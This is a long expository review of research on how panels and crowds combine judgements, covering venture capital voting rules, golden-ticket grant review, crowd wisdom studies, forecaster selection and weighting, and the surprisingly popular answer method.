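Panels that invest money often care far more about exceptional successes than solid ones. Suppose a start-up's value is the sum of five qualities, such as its team, technology and market, and each of five partners can judge a different one. Company X is worth 40 on one quality and −2 on each of the others, a total of 32. Company Y is worth 3 on every quality, a total of 15. If the partners averaged these values, X would win by 6.4 to 3.

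Now suppose the members score out of ten, with 5 as neutral. X gets 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 5.2, and Y gets five 7s. Y wins because the scale stops at 10, so X's top score is the same whether its strength is worth 5 points above neutral or 40. Rankings do even worse because they record only the order. X has an average rank of 1.8 and Y has 1.2.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has complained that when partners score deals and combine the scores, "you get the mush in the middle". Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, quote him and ask what venture capital firms do instead. They surveyed the 55 firms that had raised the most money from 2016 to 2018, and 35 responded. The average investment committee had about ten partners.

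For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60 per cent of the firms used what the researchers call a champions rule, under which one enthusiastic partner can make the investment whatever the others think. Another 30 per cent let one partner go ahead unless somebody vetoed the deal. The share using a champions rule fell to 20 per cent at the next stage and was lower still at the growth stage, where most firms required a majority or a consensus. Most of the firms invest at all three stages, so the same partners changed their rule as companies matured. This is better evidence than a comparison of different firms, because a firm's general taste for risk can't explain a change within the firm.

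Malenko and colleagues explain the change with a model much like the five-quality example. Each partner learns the value of one quality perfectly and knows nothing specific about the others, and the partners then vote yes or no. The best voting rule depends on how the qualities are distributed. If the distribution has a thin upper tail, as the normal distribution does, an outstanding company is usually very good at many things, and a majority will recognise it. If it has a heavy upper tail, as a power law does, an outstanding company usually owes nearly all its value to one extraordinary quality. Only one partner will see that quality, so a majority is likely to reject the company.

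In the model, partners also adapt to the rule. A partner's vote matters only when it tips the decision. If one yes is enough, that happens only when everyone else votes no, which is evidence against the company, so the partner should vote yes only for something remarkable. If the vote must be unanimous, it happens only when everyone else votes yes, so the partner can be less demanding. Requiring fewer votes therefore doesn't simply let more companies through, because each partner also becomes more selective.

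The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson decided that it had missed many successful ventures because it demanded too much agreement, so it began to invest whenever one committee member voted in favour. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes the change and argues that a new voting threshold may not have the effect a firm intends.

To estimate the size of the benefit, Malenko and colleagues simulated a committee of five partners who together can observe five of a company's 20 relevant qualities. They assumed that the qualities follow a power law and that half of all companies fail whatever their merits. The results for a fund that makes 25 investments were as follows.

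| Rule | Chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost | Return on an investment at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One vote out of five | 55.7% | 4.96 times |
| Three votes out of five | 20.2% | 3.19 times |
| Five votes out of five | 15.0% | 2.97 times |

These numbers probably overstate the advantage of the champions rule. The researchers note that they assumed the partners' signals were independent, which exaggerates the differences. If the partners notice many of the same things, several of them will recognise an outstanding company, and a majority rule will miss fewer such companies.

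The heavy tail is well supported. Among 8,603 rounds of venture funding with a known outcome, nearly half returned nothing. For seed rounds, even the 75th percentile was zero, but the 99th percentile was 125 times the investment, compared with 20 times for rounds at the third stage of major funding or later. The evidence that partners receive heavy-tailed signals, the model's central claim, is only indirect, because returns come years after the vote and the signals were never recorded. In *Catching outliers*, the version that *The Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues add that the firms gave catching outliers as their reason for the rule.

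In this model, the harm comes from reducing each partner's knowledge to a yes or a no, not from averaging. If the partners could tell one another exactly what they had seen, they would add up the values and make the best possible decision without voting. A ranking or a score out of ten also loses information, but less of it.

### Does disagreement mark good options or bad ones?

A single high score among low ones may come from the only partner who has understood the company, the only one who has misunderstood it, or a friend of the founder. Malenko and colleagues allow for this by assuming that each partner gives extra weight to the quality he or she judges. If this bias is strong enough, partners push through too many pet projects, and a rule that requires more agreement does better.

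The highest score is also a noisier measure than the average. Suppose that five judges make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.45 for their average and 0.67 for their highest score. A panel that picks by highest score will therefore more often choose a result because of a lucky score, and it needs a heavy tail to make up for that.

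Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, compared the two rules using records from a large American start-up accelerator, a programme that invests in young companies and trains their founders. The accelerator chose companies by their average score after a second interview. The researchers worked out which companies it would have chosen by highest score, then compared the 48 that only the average had selected with the 63 that only the highest score would have selected.

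The companies with the better averages were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business and later completed more funding rounds. The companies with the better highest scores reached valuations estimated to be nearly 50% higher, but this result was only weakly significant and was based on the 79 companies with a recorded valuation. The two groups raised about the same total funding.

The comparison favours the average because the accelerator invested in the 48 companies and rejected the 63, so its money and training may explain part of the difference in survival. The rejected companies' higher valuations are more striking because they came without that help. But companies that failed early have no later valuation, and leaving them out would make the riskier group look better than it was. A sample of 63 companies is also too small to show how often a rule finds the one investment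 in a hundred that pays for the rest.

Fitzgerald and Ray also found a reason to distrust a single judge's enthusiasm. When judges scored applications alone and on paper, those who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university scored the company 8 to 11 per cent higher than other judges did, and their scores predicted its later performance less well. Screening applicants by their lowest score at this stage would have done damage too, because almost half the companies the firm eventually backed might never have reached an interview.

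Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied disagreement in 67 competitions, where 1,054 judges scored 2,650 start-ups from 1 to 7, working individually from the same application materials. The judges disagreed so much that 62 per cent of the variation in scores was between scores for the same company, and only 38 per cent was between companies.

Among companies with the same average score, those that divided the judges did better later. Companies whose judges disagreed 20 per cent more than average went on to raise about a third more funding, and their forecast probability of being sold or listed on a stock exchange was 2 per cent higher. They were no more likely to close, so they don't seem to have been simply riskier. A panel that kept only the average score would have discarded useful information.

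The result depended on how distinctive a company was, which Gius measured by comparing the text of its description with all the others. In the less distinctive half, disagreement did not predict revenue or the chance of being sold or going public, and Gius reads this disagreement as mostly noise from inattentive or mistaken judges. Even in that half, divisive companies raised more money, possibly because investors with a champions rule fund any company that wins over a single partner. If so, funding is a poor test of whether that partner was right.

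Gius also checked whether the pattern came from lopsided companies, strong in some respects and weak in others. Controlling for this did not change the results, so disagreement predicted success, but apparently not for the reason in Malenko and colleagues' model. The difference matters to a panel because separate scores for team, product and market can identify a lopsided company but not an idea that divides people for deeper reasons.

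### Golden tickets in research funding

Research funders face the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, says peer review favours safe proposals partly because reviewers' scores are averaged, reviewers prefer feasible projects, and one reviewer's negative comments influence the others. One remedy is the golden ticket, or wildcard, which lets a reviewer choose one proposal for funding whatever the other reviewers think.

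The Villum Foundation in Denmark gives each panel member one decisive vote in a programme for untested and unconventional ideas. *Villum Experiment 2025* explains that panels deciding by consensus may exclude some breakthroughs. Three members of an international panel of 21 independently rate each anonymous application. The foundation tries to fund every application that receives a decisive vote, but it screens the applicants' CVs before the final decision, according to its *Villum Experiment selection process*.

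Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes two versions of the ticket. Reviewers who use it before they see other people's opinions may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Waiting until after a discussion can prevent this, but reviewers may then lose the confidence to use the ticket when they learn that everybody else dislikes the proposal. As some protection against favouritism, Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to justify their choice in writing, including why they expect the panel to reject the proposal.

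There is little evidence on whether golden tickets find better research. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany also uses them, and the US National Science Foundation has worked towards doing so but had published no report on its progress as of October 2025. The Villum Foundation has funded a study of its own programme, including golden tickets, which is described in Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. One publication about the programme, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025), is about a separate question, the funding rates of men and women.

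The main obstacle to testing golden tickets is small numbers, as Feliciani points out, because few projects win with a ticket that would have lost without one. Suppose one ordinary grant in 20 leads to something exceptional and golden tickets double the rate to one in ten. A study would need about 430 grants of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A panel of 21 with one ticket each can fund at most 21 such grants per call, so this would take about 20 calls, and the exceptional results might take another decade to appear. Until then, the case for golden tickets rests mostly on the argument about heavy tails and on evidence from start-ups.

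### Crowds and experts in arts funding

In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda compared how a crowd and experts judged theatre projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where the public pledges money to projects. Roberto (2014) reports in *Experts vs. Crowds* that the study covered 120 projects, each seeking at least $10,000. Sixty had missed their funding target, 40 had just met it and 20 had exceeded it. Thirty theatre experts evaluated the same projects.

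The crowd and the experts agreed substantially. Where they disagreed, the crowd had far more often funded a project the experts might have turned down than the reverse. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in later outcomes between the projects that only the crowd supported and those that both groups supported, and concluded that crowdfunding can reduce the number of good projects that go unfunded.

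Kickstarter adds up the pledges of the people who like a project, and those who dislike it cannot subtract anything. This result is sometimes taken as evidence for the wisdom of crowds, but it doesn't show that averaging people's judgements works. A play that 300 people love and 10,000 would hate can raise its money, even though its average rating would be dreadful. In that respect, crowdfunding is closer to a champions rule than to an average. The study also couldn't follow projects that the experts liked and the crowd left unfunded, so it shows only that the crowd's extra choices were no worse than the shared ones, not that the crowd had better taste.

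### Averaging values when there is no right answer

A start-up eventually makes money or closes, which gives the panel some evidence about its judgement. When people disagree about what is worth wanting, no later event provides such evidence, and there is no true value for their errors to scatter around. An average of their values can still describe the group, or serve as a compromise that treats everyone equally. It can also stand for the total benefit to the members, but only if the scores measure benefit and a point represents the same benefit on everyone's scale. Otherwise, someone who uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 has more influence than someone who stays between 4 and 6.

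Some values may not fit on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a possibility that the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, where even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Suppose one member of an ethics committee believes that consent trumps convenience, and another would trade one for the other. Whatever finite score the first member gives consent, enough convenience will outweigh it in the average, so the score distorts that member's view even before it is combined with anyone else's.

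A more technical argument holds that a group would do better to adopt the values of one member, picked at random, than the average of everybody's. The question comes up in proposals to build an AI system that acts on humanity's combined values, since the designers would have to decide how to combine them. The argument treats a person's value system as a set of values, each held with a strength *v* between 0 and 1. Every pair of values has a fixed weight *w* between −1 and 1, which is positive if the two usually recommend the same behaviour and negative if they usually recommend opposite behaviour. The internal conflict of the system is

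internal conflict = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ᵢ *v*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is low when a person holds values that support one another, and high when the person holds values that pull in opposite directions.

Suppose two people hold the same three values, with a weight of 1 between the first and second, 1 between the second and third, and −1 between the first and third. One person holds them at strengths 0, 1 and 1, and the other at 1, 1 and 0. Each has an internal conflict of −1, the lowest possible with these weights. Averaging their strengths gives ½, 1 and ½, which has a higher internal conflict of −0.75. The average is also unstable, because raising the first value from ½ to 1 brings the conflict back down to −1. Anyone who started with the averaged values and tried to make them more coherent would drift towards one of the original positions.

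The general claim follows from a comparison with a patchwork person, who takes each value from a different, randomly chosen member of the group. On average, the patchwork person has exactly as much internal conflict as the averaged value system. The argument is that real people's values conflict less than a random patchwork does, because evolution and reflection have removed some of the contradictions. If so, the averaged system has more conflict than a real person picked at random.

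The algebra is correct. More exactly, the conflict of the average exceeds the average conflict by the sum, over all pairs of values, of *w* times the covariance of the two strengths across the group. In the example, people who hold the first value strongly hold the third one weakly. The covariance is −¼ and the weight is −1, which gives the difference of ¼. Averaging therefore increases conflict when people tend to combine values that agree and avoid combining values that clash. It reduces conflict when they do the opposite. Suppose one person holds both of the clashing values at full strength and another holds neither, and ignore the remaining value. Their conflicts are 1 and 0, which average ½, but the conflict of the averaged system is only ¼.

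Because squared error is convex, the average of a group's estimates never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. Internal conflict is neither convex nor concave, so averaging can raise or lower it, and the result depends on an assumption about people. That assumption is plausible for packages of political opinions, but the model has no independent measure of the weights to check it against.

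The more serious objection is that low conflict doesn't make values good. Someone who cared only about making paperclips would have no internal conflict, and neither would a person who always betrayed others for gain. Values often conflict because of how the world is. A shopper who likes large loaves and low prices has values that clash, since large loaves cost more, but has no reason to start preferring small loaves or high prices. The sensible response is to decide how much more to pay for a larger loaf.

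A defender of the argument can reply that such trade-offs are easy, and that the trouble lies with absolute moral rules, which may contradict each other and can't be traded off. A person who must always turn the other cheek and must always fight for their country can't resolve the conflict by compromising. This reply is partly right, and it explains why contradictions are a drawback. But it shows only that coherence is one virtue of a value system among others, and the argument works only if coherence decides which system to adopt.

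Coherence can also come from bad reasoning. People who oppose a policy tend to persuade themselves both that it does great harm and that nobody would miss it, while its supporters come to believe the reverse. On abortion, one side may hold that ending a pregnancy is a grave wrong and a ban would be a minor hardship, while the other may hold that ending a pregnancy is a small matter and a ban would be a severe hardship. Each position is free of internal conflict. The average gives real weight to both the fetus and the woman, and it is worse than either position by the measure above, although a thoughtful person might well end up there.

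## Can a group tell in advance who its best judges are?

A group can often tell who its better judges are, but it can seldom tell who will be best on the next question. The main defence of the simple average is that although someone in the group usually beats it, nobody can tell who until the answer is known. That defence depends on the alternatives being worse, and a group does have some information beforehand, such as members' past records and what they expect one another to say.

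### How often the crowd wins

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (2019). Volunteer students collected 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, including country populations, dog breeds and Academy Award winners. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 1,707 people gave about 510,000 answers. On average, more than 100 people answered each question without seeing anyone else's answer. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice ones.

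On a typical numerical question, the crowd did better than 66 per cent of individuals. On a typical multiple-choice question it did better than 60 per cent, but this figure is harder to interpret because everyone who picks the right option ties. Over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd did better than 86 per cent of individuals on numerical subjects and 87 per cent on multiple-choice ones.

The crowd ranks higher over a whole subject than on a single question because it is more consistent than individuals are. Suppose it beats 65 per cent of people on every question, and each person's rank on each question is pure luck. Over 20 questions, nearly everyone's average rank would fall between the 37th and 63rd percentiles, so the crowd's average, at the 65th, would beat about 99 per cent of them. If each person's rank were the same on every question, the crowd would still beat only 65 per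 cent.

Real subjects fall between these extremes. The crowd ranked at about the 62nd percentile on the average question, both for shop prices and for populations. Over the whole subject, its rank was 32 points higher for prices, which hardly anyone was reliably good at guessing, but only 13 points higher for populations, which some people were reliably good at guessing. If choosing judges helps anywhere, it should help on subjects like populations.

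Simoiu and colleagues tried to avoid questions that everybody could answer and questions on which nobody could develop expertise, because a crowd can show little advantage on either. That choice probably makes crowds look slightly better than they would on the questions that groups face in practice.

The results for professional forecasters are less encouraging. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari examined 8,650 sets of economic forecasts from a quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average forecast beat every individual in only 1.7 per cent of the sets and beat most individuals in 66.8 per cent. They then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses were just as spread out but centred on the true value. The simulated average beat every individual 16.3 per cent of the time and most individuals 99.8 per cent of the time.

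Reia and Fontanari conclude that the wisdom of crowds is famous because people repeat its successes and forget the rest. Simoiu and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but varies a great deal from question to question.

### Why similar figures lead to different conclusions

The two sets of figures are compatible. The crowd beats about two-thirds of people on a typical question in one, and a majority of people on about two-thirds of questions in the other. The disagreement is about what to compare the crowd's performance with.

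Reia and Fontanari treat each forecast separately and test whether the crowd beats nearly everybody, as it is reputed to. Simoiu and colleagues compare the crowd with a typical member and also add up the results across the questions in a subject. A firm that needs a single forecast should care about results on separate forecasts, while a firm that will follow the same source for years should care about the totals. Reia and Fontanari did not add up each economist's results over the years, so their analysis does not show how far the crowd's rank would rise if they had.

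They also used the mean rather than the median. In one set, 85 per cent of the forecasters beat the crowd because four of the 39 were so far off that they distorted the mean. So some of the failures come from using a simple average rather than from relying on a crowd.

The choice of benchmark matters even within one study. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, used American and European surveys of economists and found that the crowd's squared error was on average 0.79 times that of the average individual, but 0.99 times that of an individual picked at random. These figures should match, because a random pick's expected squared error is by definition the average individual error. The most likely reason they differ is that ratios were averaged. For example, if the crowd's squared error is 1 and two members' are 0.5 and 3.5, the crowd's error is half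 the members' average, but its ratios to the two members' errors are 2 and 0.29, which average 1.14.

Selective attention is a fair charge against the claim that groups are smarter than their smartest members, but a weaker one against using averages in practice, because the average only has to do better than whoever the group would otherwise have followed.

### Following last year's winner

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick give an example of how a manager can go wrong by following the forecaster with the best record. *The Wall Street Journal* collected forecasts from about 50 economists every six months. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate for the second half of 2005, but for the first half of 2006 he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

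Forecasting records depend a lot on luck. Suppose one forecaster gets 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 50 per cent. After ten questions, the better forecaster has only a 59 per cent chance of being ahead and a 25 per cent chance of being behind. After a hundred questions, the chance of being ahead rises to about 91 per cent, but a forecaster who answers one question each quarter would need 25 years to answer that many.

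Credentials are not a reliable way to identify a group's best judges in advance. According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), ordinary American households predicted the inflation surge of 2021–2022 while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility.

How sure a group needs to be about who its best judge is depends on how much its members differ in accuracy. Mannes and colleagues asked people to imagine a committee of five whose forecasts of film attendance are typically off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. If their errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the average of all five is typically off by about 15, and the average of the best two by about 11. The best forecaster alone does better than either average. But if the committee sometimes follows the second-best forecaster by mistake, it must identify the best one more than 52 per cent of the time to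 beat the average of all five, and more than 88 per cent of the time to beat the average of the best two.

Mannes and colleagues then tried these strategies on real judgements. They used 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices from 40 laboratory data sets, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. At each step they ranked the judges on their earlier answers and used that ranking for the next answer. The table gives each strategy's error as a percentage of the average judge's error, so lower is better.

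| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 63 | 79 |
| Best judge on the previous question | 88 | 85 |
| Best judge on the record so far | 75 | 90 |
| Small group, chosen on the previous question | 66 | 74 |
| Small group, chosen on the record so far | 58 | 76 |

The judge with the best record did better than the average judge, so records help identify better judges. But the average of everyone's judgements was more accurate than that judge on all six economic indicators and in 27 of the 40 laboratory data sets.

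### Averaging a few good judges

Each small group in the table consists of the judges with the best past accuracy, and its judgement is the simple average of theirs. The figures are averages over groups of two to ten. A small group hedges against the risk of picking the wrong person, because its organiser only has to identify people who are probably among the better judges. Most of the benefit of averaging also comes from the first few people.

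The gain over averaging everyone was modest and depended on group size and the length of the record. In the laboratory data, groups chosen on the record so far needed seven members to do clearly better than the whole crowd, and groups chosen on the previous question alone never did. Among the economists, three members were enough when chosen on the previous round, and six when chosen on the longer record. The version Mannes and colleagues published in 2014 recommends the top five. Soll, quoted by the Fuqua School of Business, says the method is meant for choosing from 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people.

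People don't use track records well on their own. Mannes and colleagues gave 80 students the records of 11 economists and paid them for accurate forecasts of an interest rate over 24 rounds. Half could follow either one economist or the average of all 11, and they followed one economist 80 per cent of the time. The other half could also average any subset, and they most often chose two economists. Averaging all 11 every time gave a typical error of 0.48, and only 16 of the 80 students did better. Always averaging the top two from the previous round would have given 0.51, and the best small-group policy, with six economists, 0.46.

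Olsson and Loveday used forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2013 to test ten ways of choosing a small group. They tried each method on 30 combinations of place, period, variable and forecasting horizon.

| How the group was chosen | Squared error relative to the whole crowd |
|---|---|
| Ranked on all past forecasts | 1.01 |
| Ranked on the last eight quarters | 0.91 |
| Ranked on the last four quarters | 0.84 |
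| Ranked on the last quarter | 0.84 |
| Started with everyone and removed people one by one | 0.74 |

Using a long record gave no gain, perhaps because an economist who forecasts one period well may forecast the next badly. In the last method, the organiser repeatedly drops whichever member's removal most improves the accuracy of the group's average on past forecasts. Unlike a ranking of members, this takes account of how their errors offset one another.

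The 26 per cent gain is probably somewhat too high. Olsson and Loveday chose the one-quarter training period for the main comparison after an initial analysis had shown that it worked best, and the best of ten methods tested on 30 overlapping cases did well partly by luck. The general finding is more reliable, since nine of the ten methods beat the whole crowd in more than three-quarters of the cases. It also agrees with *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which reports that small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger, less selective crowds, both in prediction markets, where people bet on events, and in polls that ask for probabilities.

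On questions with only two answers, a small group can beat a large one even if its members are not chosen for skill. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, five to seven randomly selected people were likely to outperform larger crowds on questions such as who will win an election. Suppose each member is right 80 per cent of the time on half the questions, which are fairly easy, and 45 per cent of the time on the other half, which are misleading. One person is then right 62.5 per cent of the time overall, and a majority of seven 68 per cent. A majority of 101 is right only 58 per cent of the time, because it gets about 84 per cent of the misleading questions wrong. So a select group that beats a large crowd on yes-or-no questions may owe part of its success to its size.

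### Weighting people by what they add

Ranking people by their own accuracy gives them credit for being right when everyone else is too. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measured each person's contribution as the difference between the crowd's score with and without that person.

For a yes-or-no event that happens, the crowd's score is 100 − 100(1 − *m*)², where *m* is the average probability its members gave. Suppose four forecasters give the event a 40 per cent chance and a fifth gives it 80 per cent. The average is 48 per cent and the score is 73. Without the fifth forecaster the score would have been 64, so that person contributed 9 points. Without one of the others it would have been 75, so each of them contributed −2. If all five had said 80 per cent, the score would have been 96 and each person's contribution would have been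 zero.

Budescu and Chen dropped everyone whose average contribution was negative and weighted the rest by their contributions. They applied this to forecasts of 104 current events by 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions. They calculated the weights for each event from the other 103. The simple average scored 83.7 out of 100 and the weighted average scored 88.3, which closed 28 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Giving equal weights to the people who remained closed 17 per cent. Weighting all 420 by their past scores did worse than the simple average, at 77.4.

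This test let later events influence the weights for earlier ones, so Budescu and Chen added a stricter one. They forecast 90 new events using only the weights available at the time. The contribution weights beat the simple average on 71 of the 90, with a mean score of 87.9 compared with 83.6. On economic events they did worse than the simple average, scoring 78.6 compared with 83.7.

Results were also weak for economic forecasts by professionals whom the European Central Bank surveyed between 1999 and 2011. The weights raised the score from 57.9 to 61.0 for inflation and from 53.4 to 54.5 for growth. But on growth, someone who knew nothing and gave all seven ranges of outcomes the same probability would have scored 57.2. Choosing among a group's members doesn't help if none of them knows anything useful.

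The forecasters' skill didn't transfer well between inflation and growth either. Of those surveyed, 27 per cent made a positive contribution on both, 32 per cent on neither and 41 per cent on only one. If skill on one were unrelated to skill on the other, the figures would have been roughly 23, 28 and 50 per cent, so a forecaster's record on inflation was only a weak guide to their record on growth. Within inflation, though, 31 per cent of the forecasters made positive contributions in over 80 per cent of the quarters, a far steadier record than luck would produce.

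For inflation, a simple average of the six top contributors scored best, at 62.6, and groups of fewer than three did worse than the whole crowd. Budescu and Chen found that six was best by looking at the results, so a group that had to fix the number beforehand could expect a slightly lower score.

Olsson and Loveday included these weights in their comparison. Giving equal weight to everyone with a positive contribution cut the squared error by 11 per cent, and trimming that group to its best size on past data cut it by 22 per cent. Applying contribution weights to the trimmed group raised the error 22 per cent above the whole crowd's, and the results varied widely from case to case. A short record is safer for choosing people than for deciding exactly how much each should count. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman propose a test of whether a group has enough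 past judgements to trust weights over the simple average.

### Correcting the crowd as a whole

A group can also improve its estimate without knowing anything about individual members, if it knows how people in general go wrong. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, asked each of 812 people to guess how many objects were in one of five jars, which held between 54 and 27,852. Most people guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. The median guess was too low for four of the five jars, and the mean was too high for four.

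The natural logarithms of the guesses were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.87 ln *J* + 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.16 ln *J* − 0.30, where *J* is the true number of objects. For a jar of 659 objects, these formulas give an expected median of about 560 and an expected mean of about 735.

The pattern can be run backwards. If a new crowd's median guess is *M*, the corrected median is

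exp((ln *M* − 0.68) / 0.87)

so a median of 1,000 becomes about 1,285. Kao and colleagues corrected the mean in the same way. Their third method uses all the guesses and looks for the true number that would have made them most likely.

In simulations, each of these corrected figures beat each of five standard ones (the mean, the median, the geometric mean, a trimmed mean, and the midpoint of the mean and median) between 58 and 78 per cent of the time. The simulated guesses came from the fitted formulas, which favoured the corrections. When Kao and colleagues drew guesses from their real data instead, the advantage shrank, and the corrected mean beat only three of the five.

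The method needs about 200 guesses about jars whose contents are known, and another kind of task would need new corrections. It is also less reliable for very small groups. When four people guess at a jar of about 22,000 objects, the geometric mean is the most likely figure to come within 80 per cent of the true number, but the least likely to come within 30 per cent.

The most accurate method was also the one most affected by social influence. Kao and colleagues showed 602 people a computer-generated number, told them it was the average of earlier guesses, and let them guess again. 231 people kept their original guess, and the rest moved more readily towards higher numbers than towards lower ones. When the researchers simulated ten rounds of this influence, the most accurate method, which uses all the guesses, became much less accurate, particularly for full jars, while the corrected mean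 hardly changed.

Some researchers have suggested that people who resist influence know more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this resistance to improve the group's estimate. But Kao and colleagues found that people who ignored the number they were shown guessed no more accurately than anyone else.

### Asking people how sure they are

A group with no record of its members' past accuracy could use their confidence to pick its best judges. Simoiu and colleagues tested confidence as a guide by showing some respondents the three most confident answers so far before they gave their own. Other groups saw the three most recent answers, or the consensus, which was either the running median or the three most popular options.

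| What people saw | Crowd's rank on a numerical question | Crowd's rank over a numerical subject | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 86 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 88 | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 81 | 71% |
| Consensus so far | 63 | 81 | 67% |

Each crowd's rank is its position among the individuals who had seen no one else's answers. Seeing the most recent or the most confident answers made no statistically significant difference. Seeing the consensus made crowds do worse, which Simoiu and colleagues traced to poor early answers. The first three people to answer each question saw nothing, and if their combined answer happened to be poor, the crowd that saw the consensus never recovered, while the other crowds did.

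The evidence is less one-sided than it appears from the ranks. The crowd's average error on numerical questions was 22 per cent of the true value when people saw nothing and 19 per cent when they saw the consensus. Both results can be true, because a large improvement on a few badly misjudged questions can lower the average error even if the crowd does worse on many others.

### The surprisingly popular answer

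If a majority is wrong but just as confident as the people who are right, neither votes nor confidence will reveal the error. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person to answer and to predict how others will answer. The group then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their test questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. McCoy said in an interview quoted by RetailWire that only a third of a crowd of MIT students got it right.

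Suppose 67 of 100 people say yes and 33 say no. Those who say yes have no reason to expect much disagreement, and predict that 15 per cent will say no. Those who say no know about Harrisburg and know that many others don't, so they predict 30 per cent. The average prediction is 20 per cent, but 33 per cent actually say no, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

To see why the rule works, suppose everyone understands that if Philadelphia were the capital, about 5 per cent of people would say it was not, and that if it were not, about 33 per cent would. Nobody is completely sure which is true, so each person predicts a share between 5 and 33 per cent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 33 per cent, which is higher than every prediction. The same reasoning works for any yes-or-no question, provided that people are more likely to give an answer when it is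 true than when it is false, that they know roughly how much more likely, and that they report honestly.

According to MIT News, the rule made 22.2 per cent fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. It needs no past record, so a group can use it on a one-off question.

The rule fails when a minority is wrong and knows that it is a minority. Suppose 20 per cent of people believe that a moon landing was faked and predict that 10 per cent will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 5 per cent. The actual share is higher than the average prediction of 6 per cent, so the rule's answer is that the landing was faked. The rule's assumptions don't hold here, because people's beliefs about the landing depend far more on which stories they trust than on whether it happened. The rule doesn't distinguish inside knowledge from a delusion that few people share, and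 it doesn't help if nobody knows the answer.

### Extending the rule to rankings

Rankings are harder because five options can be put in 120 different orders, and nobody can sensibly predict how many people will choose each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) solved this by asking people only for their own ranking and the one they expect to be most common, or for just a top choice in place of either ranking. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extended the method to long lists by having each person rank only part of the list, and tested it on 432 people.

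The method gives each ranking *r* a score:

score of *r* = *f*(*r*) × Σ *g*(*s* | *r*) / *g*(*r* | *s*)

Here *f*(*r*) is the share of people who chose *r*, and *g*(*s* | *r*) is the share of those people who predicted that *s* would be the most common choice. The sum runs over all the rankings *s*, including *r* itself. The Philadelphia question is a simpler case, with two answers instead of many rankings. Suppose 90 per cent of those who say no expect "yes" to be the most common answer, and 10 per cent of those who say yes expect "no" to be. The score of "no" is 0.33 × (1 + 0.9/0.1), or 3.3. The score of "yes" is 0.67 × (1 + 0.1/0.9), or about 0.74. An answer scores well when its supporters expect to be outnumbered and the other side doesn't.

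*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with 1,152 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants ranked four or five countries by population, films by box-office earnings, or paintings by auction price. The table shows how well the group's ranking of the items in a question matched the true order, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

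| What people gave | Items | Borda count | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ranking and predicted ranking | 4 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Own ranking and predicted ranking | 5 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Own top three and predicted ranking | 5 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Own first choice and predicted first choice | 5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The Borda count did little better than a random ordering. The extra question made a very large difference when people predicted a full ranking, but a much smaller one when they gave only first choices. The researchers also used the answers to rebuild the full list of 36 items. When they combined first choices with Maximin, which scores each option by its weakest head-to-head result, the surprisingly popular rule did slightly worse than votes alone, at 0.38 against 0.40.

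The gains are large enough to need replication. In the five-item experiment, 432 people each answered 12 of 324 questions, an average of 16 answers per question. With 120 possible orders, 16 people will seldom agree on a whole ranking, so the shares in the formula are based on very few answers. Yet the gains were larger than in the four-item experiment, which had an average of 40 answers per question and only 24 possible orders.

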